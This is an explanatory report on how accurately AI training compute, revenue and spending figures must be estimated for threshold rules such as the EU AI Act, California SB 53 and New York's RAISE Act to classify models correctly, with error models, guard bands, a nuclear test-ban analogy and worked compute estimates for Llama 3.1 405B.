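# How accurate estimates of AI training compute, cost and capability need to be for threshold rules to work

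## Which numbers trigger AI rules, and what can go wrong with them?

Most laws on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) apply only to the largest models or the companies that build them. They identify these by how much computation went into training the model, how much revenue the developer earns, or how much it has spent. The value at which a rule's duties begin is its threshold. Above it, the developer may have to publish a safety plan, assess its models for dangerous abilities and report accidents to a government office, while below it the developer has few or no duties under the rule. Tax and environmental law have used thresholds for decades, but AI law has used them for only a few years. The company that would bear the duties usually calculates the number itself.

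### What the laws count, and why

A modern AI model contains billions of adjustable values called parameters. During training, the developer runs vast amounts of text, images or other data through the model and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch. Computers do this mostly through arithmetic on numbers in a format called floating point. Each addition or multiplication is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it, as the relevant rule defines it.

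Lawmakers write the totals as powers of ten because they are so large. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 (a thousand trillion) operations per second without a pause, would reach 10^25 FLOP in under twelve days and 10^26 in just under four months.

The legal thresholds count the total operations used to train a model, but the abbreviation for this total is easily confused with FLOPS, the operations per second that engineers use to rate chips. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, mistakenly defines the thresholds as operations per second.

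Legislators worry about what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network, and they use training compute as a stand-in for these abilities. The European Commission, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), judged that models and their uses vary too much for a precise list of the abilities that should bring a model under the law. Training compute combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples into a single figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission still calls it an "imperfect proxy" and says it may change its approach as the technology and the market evolve.

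Developers can also estimate training compute earlier than they can measure capability. Nobody can test a model before it exists, but a developer has to set aside computing resources before a large training run begins. The preamble to the EU's AI Act relies on this when it assumes that providers can know, before training ends, whether a model will cross the threshold.

Compute also tracks cost. According to a statement in a California Legislature bill analysis, companies at the 10^26 level spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. A high threshold therefore also exempts small firms, as California's lawmakers intended. In the opening findings of *California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in the legislative database AGORA, they wrote of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also acknowledged that models from such companies may one day pose catastrophic risks,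 and that the state may then need another law.

### The thresholds and the duties they trigger

The AI Act is applied using two compute thresholds, which differ in legal standing. The lower one helps decide whether a model is "general-purpose", meaning that it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This threshold comes from the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts, rather than from the Act itself. Under the guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The figure is only an indication. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model below 10^23 FLOP can still qualify.

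The Act itself sets the upper threshold, 10^25 FLOP. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Systemic risk is roughly the risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society.

SB 53 sets its compute threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. A company that trains a model above that threshold is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has considerably more obligations. Late amendments to the bill raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *SB 53*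 (2025).

New York and Illinois have adopted the same two thresholds, but neither law is in force yet. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's text. Illinois followed in July 2026 and went further than the other two states by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays that audit, and the safety framework it would examine, until 2028.

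Congress has passed nothing comparable. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were under discussion in early December 2026. A revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations and set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let a federal body require developers to limit how fast capabilities grow or the inputs they use in development. Under such a rule, a measured quantity would serve as a limit as well as a trigger.

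The first version of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a federal bill from July 2026, keeps the compute threshold of 10^26 and adds a second test based on money. It sorts developers by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. The spending test would cover a company that invests heavily before it earns much.

| Rule | Status, December 2026 | Trigger | Main duties |
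|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | Applies since August 2025 | More than 10^23 FLOP, and generates language, or images or video from text (indicative) | Keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of training content; some exemptions for open-source models |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Applies since August 2025 | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model |
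| California SB 53, frontier developer | In force | More than 10^26 operations | Publish a basic transparency report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| California SB 53, large frontier developer | In force | The same, plus revenue above $500 million | Also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise assessments of catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
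| New York RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Same two lines as California | Similar to California, with incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement and share the cost of oversight |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | From January 1, 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Same two lines as California | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers |
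| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text, large developer | Bill, since revised | More than 10^26 operations, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending in 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; commission a yearly compliance audit |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text, very large developer | Bill, since revised | The same compute line, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending in 36 months | Also undergo assessment by a federally licensed verifier |

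A model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train is above the European threshold of 10^25 and carries the full systemic-risk duties there, but it is below the 10^26 threshold in all three American state laws. If a company with $400 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, California requires a short transparency report and notice of any serious incident. If a larger firm owns that company, their combined revenue counts, and the heavier duties apply to the same model.

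None of these triggers is a test score, though scores have legal weight elsewhere in the same laws. SB 53 requires large developers to define in their own frameworks the capability levels at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The AI Act lets the Commission add benchmarks (standardised tests) to its criteria for systemic risk.

### How a threshold can misfire

Suppose an airline charges extra for suitcases over 23 kilograms and lets passengers weigh their bags at home and declare the result. Some passengers have scales that read a little high one day and a little low the next. Error that scatters in both directions like this is called noise, and it averages out over many cases. Other scales always read a kilogram light. Error that pushes figures one way is called bias, and weighing more bags does not remove it.

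A suitcase that weighs 23.4 kilograms but is declared at 22.8 is a missed case, because it is above the threshold but recorded as below it. One that weighs 22.7 but is recorded as 23.2 is a wrongly included case, and its owner pays a fee they don't owe. Noise produces both kinds of mistake, whereas scales that read too low produce only missed cases. Noise cancels out when the airline adds up the load of the whole aircraft, but not for the owner of one bag. AI laws classify one model or one company at a time, so noise doesn't cancel out in those decisions either.

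Even with perfect scales, an airline's baggage weight limit could have two problems. The definition may be incomplete, because the airline may not have said whether a coat strapped to the outside counts. And if the limit exists to protect baggage handlers' backs, weight is only part of what matters, since a 22-kilogram case with a broken handle may do more damage than a 24-kilogram one with good wheels. The difference between what a rule measures and what it is meant to control is the proxy gap.

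Similar problems all arise in the AI laws. On measurement, the Commission asks for estimates to two significant figures and accepts a 30% margin of error. Even rounding matters near the threshold, because 9.96 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25 both round to 1.0 × 10^25, but only the second exceeds the threshold.

The legal definitions of training compute leave room for dispute. California, New York and Illinois count "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU's text mentions only floating-point operations. On a literal reading, a model trained partly in integer arithmetic could therefore have two different totals. The state laws also count compute used for later fine-tuning (further training for particular uses), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and "other material modifications", but the definitions in California's SB 53 do not specify which modifications are material.

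The July text of the FRONTIER Act adds the computation for any "substantial modification" to the total, but it defines that term as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model. One example it gives is releasing the model's parameters, which involves no training.

It is also not obvious where one model ends and the next begins, because developers merge models, compress them and use one to train another. The Commission counts from the large pre-training run, the first and usually biggest stage of training, and treats everything the same provider later develops from it as part of the same model. This prevents a company from splitting a total across versions it calls separate. It also means that a model can cross 10^25 long after its release, through a series of small updates.

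EU rules partly address the proxy gap. The provider of a model above 10^25 may argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, and the Commission may designate a model below the line if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. California's and New York's statutes have no such procedure for single cases, so they cover a harmless model above 10^26 and exclude a dangerous one below it until someone changes the definition.

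### Who works out the number, and who can dispute it

The European Commission expects providers to estimate cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run starts. A provider whose estimate passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, with the estimate and the method used. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking actual and expected compute throughout the model's life in case the total later passes it.

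The provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, using actual or forecast benchmark results or technical details of the model. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Safety measures do not help its case, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk and not as evidence that the risk is absent. The Commission can reverse a decision in the provider's favour if it was based on substantially incomplete or incorrect information. It can also classify a model whose provider did not notify it, and fine the provider.

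The American state laws handle this much more loosely. In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer once it has begun training a model for which it has used, or "intends to use", enough computing power, so planned compute can count. The Illinois text omits the words about intention, so the status of a half-finished run is less clear there. California does not require companies to report their training compute to anyone. Its transparency report covers matters such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. New York will publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, but the contents the statute prescribes are names, addresses, owners and contacts.

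A developer that places itself below 10^26 therefore gives officials no figure to question. The Illinois audit does not close this gap, because only a company that already counts as a large frontier developer has to hire an auditor. New York's new oversight office could narrow it, because the RAISE Act lets the office add to what the disclosure statement must contain and consider further reporting requirements. However, the statement is due only from companies that accept that they are covered.

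California's legislature foresaw part of the problem. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, how simple that judgement is, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, lists which companies the law should cover among the design choices the state still has to make.

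## When does an error in the number change the outcome?

If a developer reports half the computation it used to train a model, its legal duties may not change. A total of 4 × 10^25 FLOP would be reported as 2 × 10^25, which is still above the European threshold of 10^25. But if the true total is 1.1 × 10^25, an under-count of only 10% gives 9.9 × 10^24, and the stricter rules would not apply to the model.

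An error therefore matters only when it puts a model on the wrong side of the threshold. How accurate the figures need to be depends on how many models are close enough to the threshold for this to happen, and on the consequences of each kind of mistake. A simple calculation can quantify both. Its inputs are illustrative, because nobody has published a representative set of errors in developers' compute figures.

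### The chance of missing one model

Errors in compute estimates tend to be proportional to the total. If an engineer's estimate of the share of peak speed each chip achieved is 10% too high, the total is also 10% too high. It is therefore easier to work in base-10 logarithms, where a factor of ten is a distance of 1 and a doubling is about 0.30.

Suppose that the logarithm of the reported figure equals the logarithm of the true one, plus a bias b and some noise. The bias is the same in every report and is negative when developers under-count. The noise follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of zero and a typical size (standard deviation) of s. Take a model whose true compute is r times the threshold. The rule misses it if bias and noise together push the reported figure below the line, and the chance of that is

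P(missed) = Φ(−(log10 r + b) / s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The expression in the inner brackets is the model's distance above the line once the bias has taken effect. Dividing by s converts that distance into multiples of the typical noise.

One value for s can be based on the 30% margin of error that the European Commission accepts. Providers may choose any estimation method and judge for themselves whether it meets the margin. The guidelines don't specify what share of errors the margin should cover, but if it covers 95%, s is log10(1.3) divided by 1.96, or 0.058. A much rougher estimate might be within a factor of three of the truth 90% of the time, which makes s log10(3) divided by 1.645, or 0.29. These two cases are called 30% noise and threefold noise below.

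With no bias and 30% noise, a model at 1.5 times the threshold is three standard deviations above it, and the rule misses the model about 0.1% of the time. With threefold noise, the model is only 0.6 standard deviations above the threshold, and the rule misses it 27% of the time. The last column of the table shows a biased case, in which every developer reports half the true figure and the noise is 30%.

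| True compute as a multiple of the threshold | Missed with 30% noise | Missed with threefold noise | Missed with 30% noise and every figure halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 24% | 44% | almost 100% |
| 1.5 | 0.1% | 27% | 98% |
| 2 | almost 0 | 15% | 50% |
| 3 | almost 0 | 5% | 0.1% |

However small the noise, an unbiased estimate will miss a model just above the threshold nearly 50% of the time. Better accuracy narrows the range in which the classification is close to a coin toss. With 30% noise, that range ends well before 1.5 times the threshold, but with threefold noise it extends past twice the threshold.

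The very small percentages are unreliable, because a developer that forgets to count an entire training run makes a far larger error than a bell curve fitted to everyday estimates would predict.

### Why bias does more damage than noise

Adding up these chances across models gives the number a regulator can expect the rule to miss. If models near the line are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with L models per factor of ten in compute, noise alone causes the rule to miss about 0.4 × L × s of them. (The 0.4 is the height of the standard bell curve at its centre.) A steady under-count shifts every model down by the same distance, |b|, so the rule misses all L × |b| models within that distance above the line.

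With 50 models per factor of ten, the expected numbers are roughly as follows.

| Error in the reported figures | Missed cases | Wrongly included cases |
|---|---|---|
| 30% noise | 1 | 1 |
| Threefold noise | 6 | 6 |
| True total always 1.3 times the reported one | 6 | 0 |
| True total always twice the reported one | 15 | 0 |
| True total always twice the reported one, plus threefold noise | 16 | 1 |

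If every report gives half the true figure, the error in each is smaller than threefold random noise often produces, but more than twice as many models wrongly fall below the threshold. Noise lifts about as many models over the threshold as it drops below it, so the regulator supervises roughly the right number of models, though some are the wrong ones. A systematic under-count only moves models below the threshold, so the regulator supervises too few.

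The difference between random noise and consistent underestimation grows when a company trains several models. Suppose it trains three, each at 1.5 times the threshold. If the errors are independent, threefold noise puts all three estimates below the threshold only about 2% of the time. Halving every estimate, with no noise, puts all three below it every time. This matters particularly for the American state laws, which cover a company once one of its models is recorded above the threshold. A developer that keeps training large models is therefore unlikely to stay outside those laws through noise alone. Under the AI Act, a correct estimate for a later model does not make up for missing an earlier one.

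The third row of the table shows a weakness in the Commission's margin, which limits the size of an error but not its direction. If every provider's true total were 1.3 times its reported one, they would all be at the limit of what the guidelines allow, and the rule would miss about as many models as it would under threefold noise. This could happen without bad faith if providers all used a formula that left out part of the work.

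These counts assume that models lie evenly around the line. If more models lie below it than above, as is likely where few companies can afford the largest runs, noise will wrongly include more models than it wrongly excludes. The counts also depend on L, and forecasts of how many models will pass each line vary. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends aiming compute thresholds at the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If 15 such models lay evenly across the factor of ten above a line, threefold noise would wrongly exclude one or two of them, and estimates that were consistently half the true value would exclude four or five, a serious loss for a rule meant to cover so few models.

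### What each mistake costs

When the rule misses a model above 10^25 FLOP, its provider avoids the systemic-risk duties. This will usually do no harm, but it slightly raises the chance of a large harm, so it is hard to estimate how much harm to expect.

The effects of wrongly including a model are more predictable: extra staff time, testing and paperwork. The developer also loses an exemption, which thresholds often grant to foster innovation, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds the same tension in choosing the threshold. It calls 10^24, which is below the level of the most advanced models, the most cautious option, but warns that this threshold may create unnecessary burdens.

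None of these works quantifies the harm from either mistake, so suppose for illustration that a missed case does ten times as much harm as a wrong inclusion. A regulator receives a figure below the threshold but thinks the true total is above it with probability p. If the harm from a wrong inclusion counts as 1, the expected harm is 10p from leaving the model out and 1 − p from treating it as covered. Treating the model as covered therefore does less expected harm whenever p is more than 1/11, or about 9%.

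If the figures are unbiased and models are spread evenly around the threshold, a model whose reported figure is 1.34 standard deviations below the threshold has a 9% chance of being above it. The regulator should then act on any reported figure above 10^(−1.34 × s) times the threshold, where s is the standard deviation of the error in log10 units. That is about 0.84 times the threshold with 30% noise and 0.41 times with threefold noise, or 8.4 × 10^24 and 4.1 × 10^24 for the European threshold of 10^25.

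With 50 models per factor of ten and threefold noise, lowering the action limit to 0.41 of the threshold cuts missed cases from about 6 to fewer than 1, but raises wrong inclusions from 6 to 20. Total loss, measured in units of one wrong inclusion, still falls from about 64 to 26. With 30% noise and an action limit of 0.84, the loss is only about 5, because the regulator needs to include just four extra models to avoid nearly all the misses. Under these assumptions, total loss is proportional to the noise, s, so halving s halves the loss. A regulator can use this to decide how much improvement in measurement is worth paying for.

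When estimates are more accurate, the action limit also depends less on how much worse a missed case is than a wrong inclusion. If a missed case is 100 times as bad, the limit moves from 0.84 to 0.73 with 30% noise, and from 0.41 to 0.21 with threefold noise. People who disagree sharply about the dangers of AI would therefore disagree much less about where to act if the estimates were accurate.

Missed cases arguably shouldn't all count equally. A model at 1.05 times the threshold is hardly more dangerous than one at 0.95, and the threshold is a round number that nobody derived from a measured jump in risk. If the harm from a miss is instead proportional to the model's distance above the threshold on the logarithmic scale, the harm from noise grows with the square of s. Reducing noise from threefold to 30% then cuts that harm by a factor of 25, compared with 5 when all misses count equally,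 and most of the remaining misses barely matter. On this view, regulators should worry less about precision near the threshold and more about preventing gross errors. Bias remains the larger problem, since estimates that are systematically half the true value still do about twice the harm of threefold noise.

### Guard bands

A guard band is the gap between a legal limit and the value at which someone acts on it. The standard treatment is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), better known as JCGM 106, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) publishes on behalf of a joint committee of international measurement bodies. It covers anything that has to meet a numerical limit, from kitchen scales to waste water.

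Its simplest rule has no guard band. An item passes if its measured value is within the limit, and both sides share the consequences of mistakes. Close to the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can reach 50%.

Under "guarded acceptance", an item passes only if its measured value is inside the limit by some margin. The action limits of 0.84 and 0.41 work this way, since a developer counts as below the threshold only when its figure is well below it. A common industrial default sets the margin at twice the standard deviation of the measurement error, so a passing item has at most a 2.3% chance of being outside the limit. For training compute, that default would put the action limit at 0.77 of the threshold with 30% noise and 0.26 with threefold noise.

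"Guarded rejection" does the opposite, and suits an authority that wants clear evidence before it punishes anyone. In the guide's example, a police radar's readings have a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, the police should issue tickets only from about 107 km/h.

A compute rule could set different standards of proof for supervision and for fines. A reported 8.5 × 10^24 might be enough to bring a developer under supervision, while a fine for exceeding 10^25 might require 95% confidence that the model had done so. To give that confidence, the reported figure would have to reach about 1.25 × 10^25 with 30% noise, or 3 × 10^25 with threefold noise.

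OIML's guide shows that guard bands cause waste. In one example, a factory makes 100 electrical resistors, of which 90 meet the specification. An inspection with a small guard band passes 84 resistors, only one of them faulty, but rejects seven good ones along with nine faulty ones. The guide leaves the balance between passing faulty items and rejecting good ones to those who bear the costs, as a business or policy decision.

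A third response to a doubtful reading is to measure again. For AI models, this could make a wide guard band much less burdensome. The 20 wrongly included developers in the example above might at first have to give the regulator only a more careful estimate, and take on the full duties only if that estimate came out above the line.

Guard bands protect poorly against bias. The guide's calculations assume that whoever took the measurement has corrected for every significant systematic error they know about, so the bands don't account for errors nobody has recognised. If every reported figure is half the true value, a model can reach nearly 1.7 times the threshold before it hits an action limit set at 0.84 times the threshold. To make the band wide enough, a regulator would need to know the size of the bias, and it could then correct the figures instead.

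### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same problem with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which they signed in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the explosive power of 150,000 tons of TNT. Both governments said they would observe the limit, but the treaty was still unratified in 1988, partly because US senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. That year the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency of Congress, examined the evidence in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*.

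American analysts estimated the power, or yield, of a Soviet test from its seismic waves. They had worked out the relation between wave size and yield mainly from explosions of known yield in Nevada. But for comparable explosions, the waves they relied on most were about twice as large from the main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, as from Nevada. The rock deep beneath the Nevada site is unusually hot and absorbs much of the energy, while the Kazakhstan site stands on old, cold rock that transmits the waves strongly. Evernden and Marsh (1987) also attribute the difference to variations in the Earth's crust and upper mantle. A Soviet test that complied with the treaty could therefore look like a violation if analysts applied the Nevada relation to it.

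Panels of seismologists repeatedly advised the US government to subtract more for this bias, and the government raised its correction several times in about a decade. Whether Soviet tests appeared to exceed the 150-kiloton limit depended on the size of the correction. With a smaller correction, about 10 of the more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above 150 kilotons. The six largest tests at the Kazakh site between 1976 and 1986 had an average estimated yield of 149.7 kilotons when the calculation used a larger correction and, where available, two kinds of seismic wave.

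Even a perfect correction would have left some apparent violations. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, random error will put about half of the estimates above the limit. The same method also put about as many American tests as Soviet tests above 150 kilotons. The Reagan administration nevertheless declared in 1987 that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation". The Office of Technology Assessment found that all the estimates were within the range expected for a country that complied.

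Officials also disagreed about how to interpret the measurement error. They usually described the seismic method as accurate to within a factor of two, 95% of the time. In early 1987 the Defense Department told the Senate that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore, "with 95 percent probability", have been as large as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading, because the chance that a 300-kiloton test would register at 150 or less was under 1 in 40. (The formula above gives the same answer, with r = 2 and s = 0.154.) The chance of this happening was about 1 in 1,600 for two such tests in a row and about 1 in 64,000 for three.

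The agency concluded that a country could exploit a systematic error in its favour but not a random one, because it could not know in advance which way a random error would go. Random error was as likely to overstate the yield of a 300-kiloton test as to understate it.

That reassurance applies only partly to AI, because an AI developer calculates its own figure and sees it before filing, whereas the United States made its own estimates of Soviet tests. Suppose a developer makes two honest, independent estimates, each with threefold noise, and reports the lower one. Its typical report will be about 30% below the truth, even though neither estimate was biased. Freedom to choose among methods can therefore turn noise into bias even without deliberate under-reporting.

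For nuclear tests, combining several types of seismic wave would reduce the noise. The agency estimated that this could lower the uncertainty from a factor of two to about 1.5 or 1.6. Removing most of the remaining bias required calibrating the estimates against a few explosions at the Soviet site whose yields were known by other means. The agency expected calibration to lower the uncertainty to a factor of 1.3.

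The Reagan administration preferred a system called CORRTEX, which times the bomb's shock wave as it crushes a cable in a nearby hole. It too was accurate to a factor of 1.3 for larger tests, but it required American staff and equipment at the Soviet site for every test. The agency suggested using it for a few calibration tests and relying on seismology after that.

Politics partly determined how much accuracy was considered enough. In 1974 seismology could measure nuclear test yields to within a factor of two, and officials judged that adequate. They used a 90% confidence level, so their "factor of two" allowed more error than the same phrase did in 1988. The accepted standard later became a factor of 1.3. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, many believed that officials had chosen it only because CORRTEX could achieve it. The agency argued that the standard should depend on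 how much protection the country needed against a violation.

On the reading used above, the Commission's 30% margin also amounts to a factor of 1.3 at 95% confidence. So European law requires about the same accuracy from developers as American officials demanded of nuclear monitoring in the late 1980s.

The treaty's negotiators had allowed for some error. A bomb can explode with more force than its designers planned, so the two sides agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations about them. The agency compared enforcing the treaty to enforcing a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, where police ignore a reading of 58.7 but issue a ticket above 65. By that standard, a measured yield would have had to reach about 180 to 190 kilotons before anyone concluded that a violation was likely. The agency also advised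 negotiators to set a threshold where small breaches would not especially benefit the side that committed them.

The Senate unanimously consented to ratification on 25 September 1990, sixteen years after the treaty was signed. According to van der Vink and Paine, the vote came after negotiators had finished extensive verification protocols.

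## How accurately can developers measure their own training compute?

A developer can estimate its training compute from the chips it used or from the model's design. For Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, the two methods give totals about 16% apart. A gap of that size matters only for a model close to a threshold. Newer training techniques can cause much larger errors if the developer applies the standard formulas without adjusting them. People also disagree about which work counts as training, and the total can change even more depending on what they include.

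### Counting chips and time

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute, N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran, in seconds, and H is each chip's peak speed in operations per second. U is the utilisation, the average share of peak speed the run achieved. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

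A developer knows how many chips it used and can look up their peak speed, but it is harder to determine utilisation, the share of that peak the chips actually achieve. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for other calculations to finish, and language-model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% of peak, according to Erben and colleagues. The European Commission assumed 50% in its worked examples. One example is a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, its training compute is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, but it could be anywhere from 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP at 20% to 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP at 60%.

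The developer can measure how fast the model processes its training data, which is better than assuming a utilisation figure. Engineers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying that speed by the number of operations the model should need for each piece of data, then dividing by the chips' peak operations per second. This makes the hardware method partly circular for a finished run, because the utilisation figure already contains an estimate based on the model's design. The two methods will therefore tend to agree even if that estimate is wrong.

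Peak speed also depends on how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Halving the bits, for example from 16 to 8, typically doubles the speed. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so the developer has to use the same peak speed for H as it used to calculate U. If it measures utilisation against the 16-bit peak but multiplies by the 8-bit peak, its total will be twice the correct figure, and the opposite mistake will halve it.

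Many training runs mix number formats, and sometimes one chip trains a model in 16-bit precision while generating text in 8-bit. Erben and colleagues report that developers cannot measure utilisation separately for processes that share a chip in this way. They recommend using the peak speed of the lowest-precision format, which tends to overestimate compute.

### Counting the arithmetic in the model

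The architecture method starts from the model itself:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the model processes in training. Data counts each time the model processes it. In one of the Commission's examples, a model processed 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter per token. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, takes about 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, or 4. The formula suits dense transformers. Transformers are the type of neural network behind most language models, and in a dense one every parameter helps process every token.

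A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks but uses only a few of them for each token, so P should include only the parameters in use. A hypothetical model that has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token and trains on 10 trillion tokens would need 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Putting all 600 billion parameters into the formula would give 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is fifteen times too high and would wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

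Long texts cause the opposite error, an underestimate, because the simple formula ignores attention, the step in which transformers compare each token with the others in the same text. For Llama, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's 3.8 × 10^25 with a detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10^25. Most of the training texts were about 8,000 tokens long, but about 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens. If attention explains the whole difference and grows in proportion to length, it added about 4% to the work on the shorter texts and about 65% on the longer ones. A developer that trained mainly on very long texts could therefore fall well outside the Commission's 30% margin if it relied on the simple formula.

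The Commission warns that the formula works only for "large" models, but its test for this is too weak, apparently because it misstated the condition in the paper it cites. Under the Commission's test, the number of parameters must be well above one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the model's input, so a model with a billion parameters would pass even with an input of several billion tokens. The cited paper, a 2020 study of scaling laws by Kaplan and colleagues, instead compares the input length with the width of the model's layers, which is far smaller than the number of parameters.

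Reinforcement learning can cause larger errors. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates its attempts, and the developer adjusts the model towards the better ones. Generating an attempt needs only forward passes, which take about 2 operations per parameter per token, but the model may generate far more text than it learns from. Suppose it writes ten answers for each one the developer trains it on. For each token in the chosen answer, generation then takes about 20 operations per parameter and training takes about 6. If D includes only the tokens used for training, the formula misses about 77% of the work.

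AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, was an extreme case. Searching for each move took about 540 times as much computation as training on it, according to Erben and colleagues. In language models, the share of compute spent after pre-training varies enormously. DeepSeek spent roughly 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on these later stages. For Tülu 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama, one such stage took about 0.001% of the compute used for the original Llama model. Erben and colleagues found few other examples because DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models that had shared details.

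The hardware method automatically includes reinforcement learning, because the chips generate outputs as well as train the model. However, they may run at a different share of their peak performance when generating than when training, so the developer needs a separate utilisation figure for each.

Very low precision makes it harder to say what counts as an operation. Some experimental networks store each parameter in a single bit and replace most multiplications with additions. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could then fall to about 0.16, but they get this number by comparing how much energy the operations use, while the thresholds count operations. If an addition counts the same as a multiplication, as Erben and colleagues recommend, the reduction would be much smaller.

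### Both methods applied to Llama 3.1 405B

Commonly cited figures for Llama's training are 15.6 trillion tokens and 30.84 million H100 hours, at a utilisation of about 40%. The first two fit what Erben and colleagues report. Their total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for a model with 405 billion parameters implies 15.6 trillion tokens. The 30.84 million hours come to 78 days on the 16,384 chips they say Meta used, which is within the two to four months that large runs usually take. The utilisation figure is a round number and the least certain of the three.

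| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Hardware | 30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion per second × 0.40 | 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP |

Including attention raises the architecture estimate to 4.06 × 10^25, which closes nearly half of the gap. Rounding could explain all of the remaining 8%, since the two totals would match if the true utilisation were 37%. The chip-hours might also include some work outside the main run. Erben and colleagues estimate that one kind of later fine-tuning took about 1% as much compute as pre-training. Interruptions could add a little more. A chip failed about every three hours, and if Meta's engineers measured utilisation only while everything was working, multiplying it by all the chip-hours would count some idle time as training.

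The gap has no legal effect for Llama, because both totals are well above 10^25 and well below 10^26. But a run with a quarter of the tokens and a quarter of the chip-hours would come to 9.5 × 10^24 by one method and 1.1 × 10^25 by the other.

Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough detail. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is larger than the gap for Llama. This comparison shows how closely the estimates agree, but not how accurate they are, because both estimates for a model can leave out the same stage of training and so match while being wrong.

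Erben and colleagues propose that developers calculate both figures and report their geometric mean, the square root of their product. An annex to their study recommends the harmonic mean instead, but the two are almost identical unless the estimates are far apart. For Llama, the geometric mean is 4.1 × 10^25, very close to the detailed calculation. Averaging helps when both estimates contain ordinary random errors, but it does harm when one of them leaves something out. If chip records correctly show 1.2 × 10^25, but the formula gives 8 × 10^24 because it ignores text the model generated during reinforcement learning, the geometric mean is 9.8 × 10^24, which is below the threshold even though the correct figure is above it.

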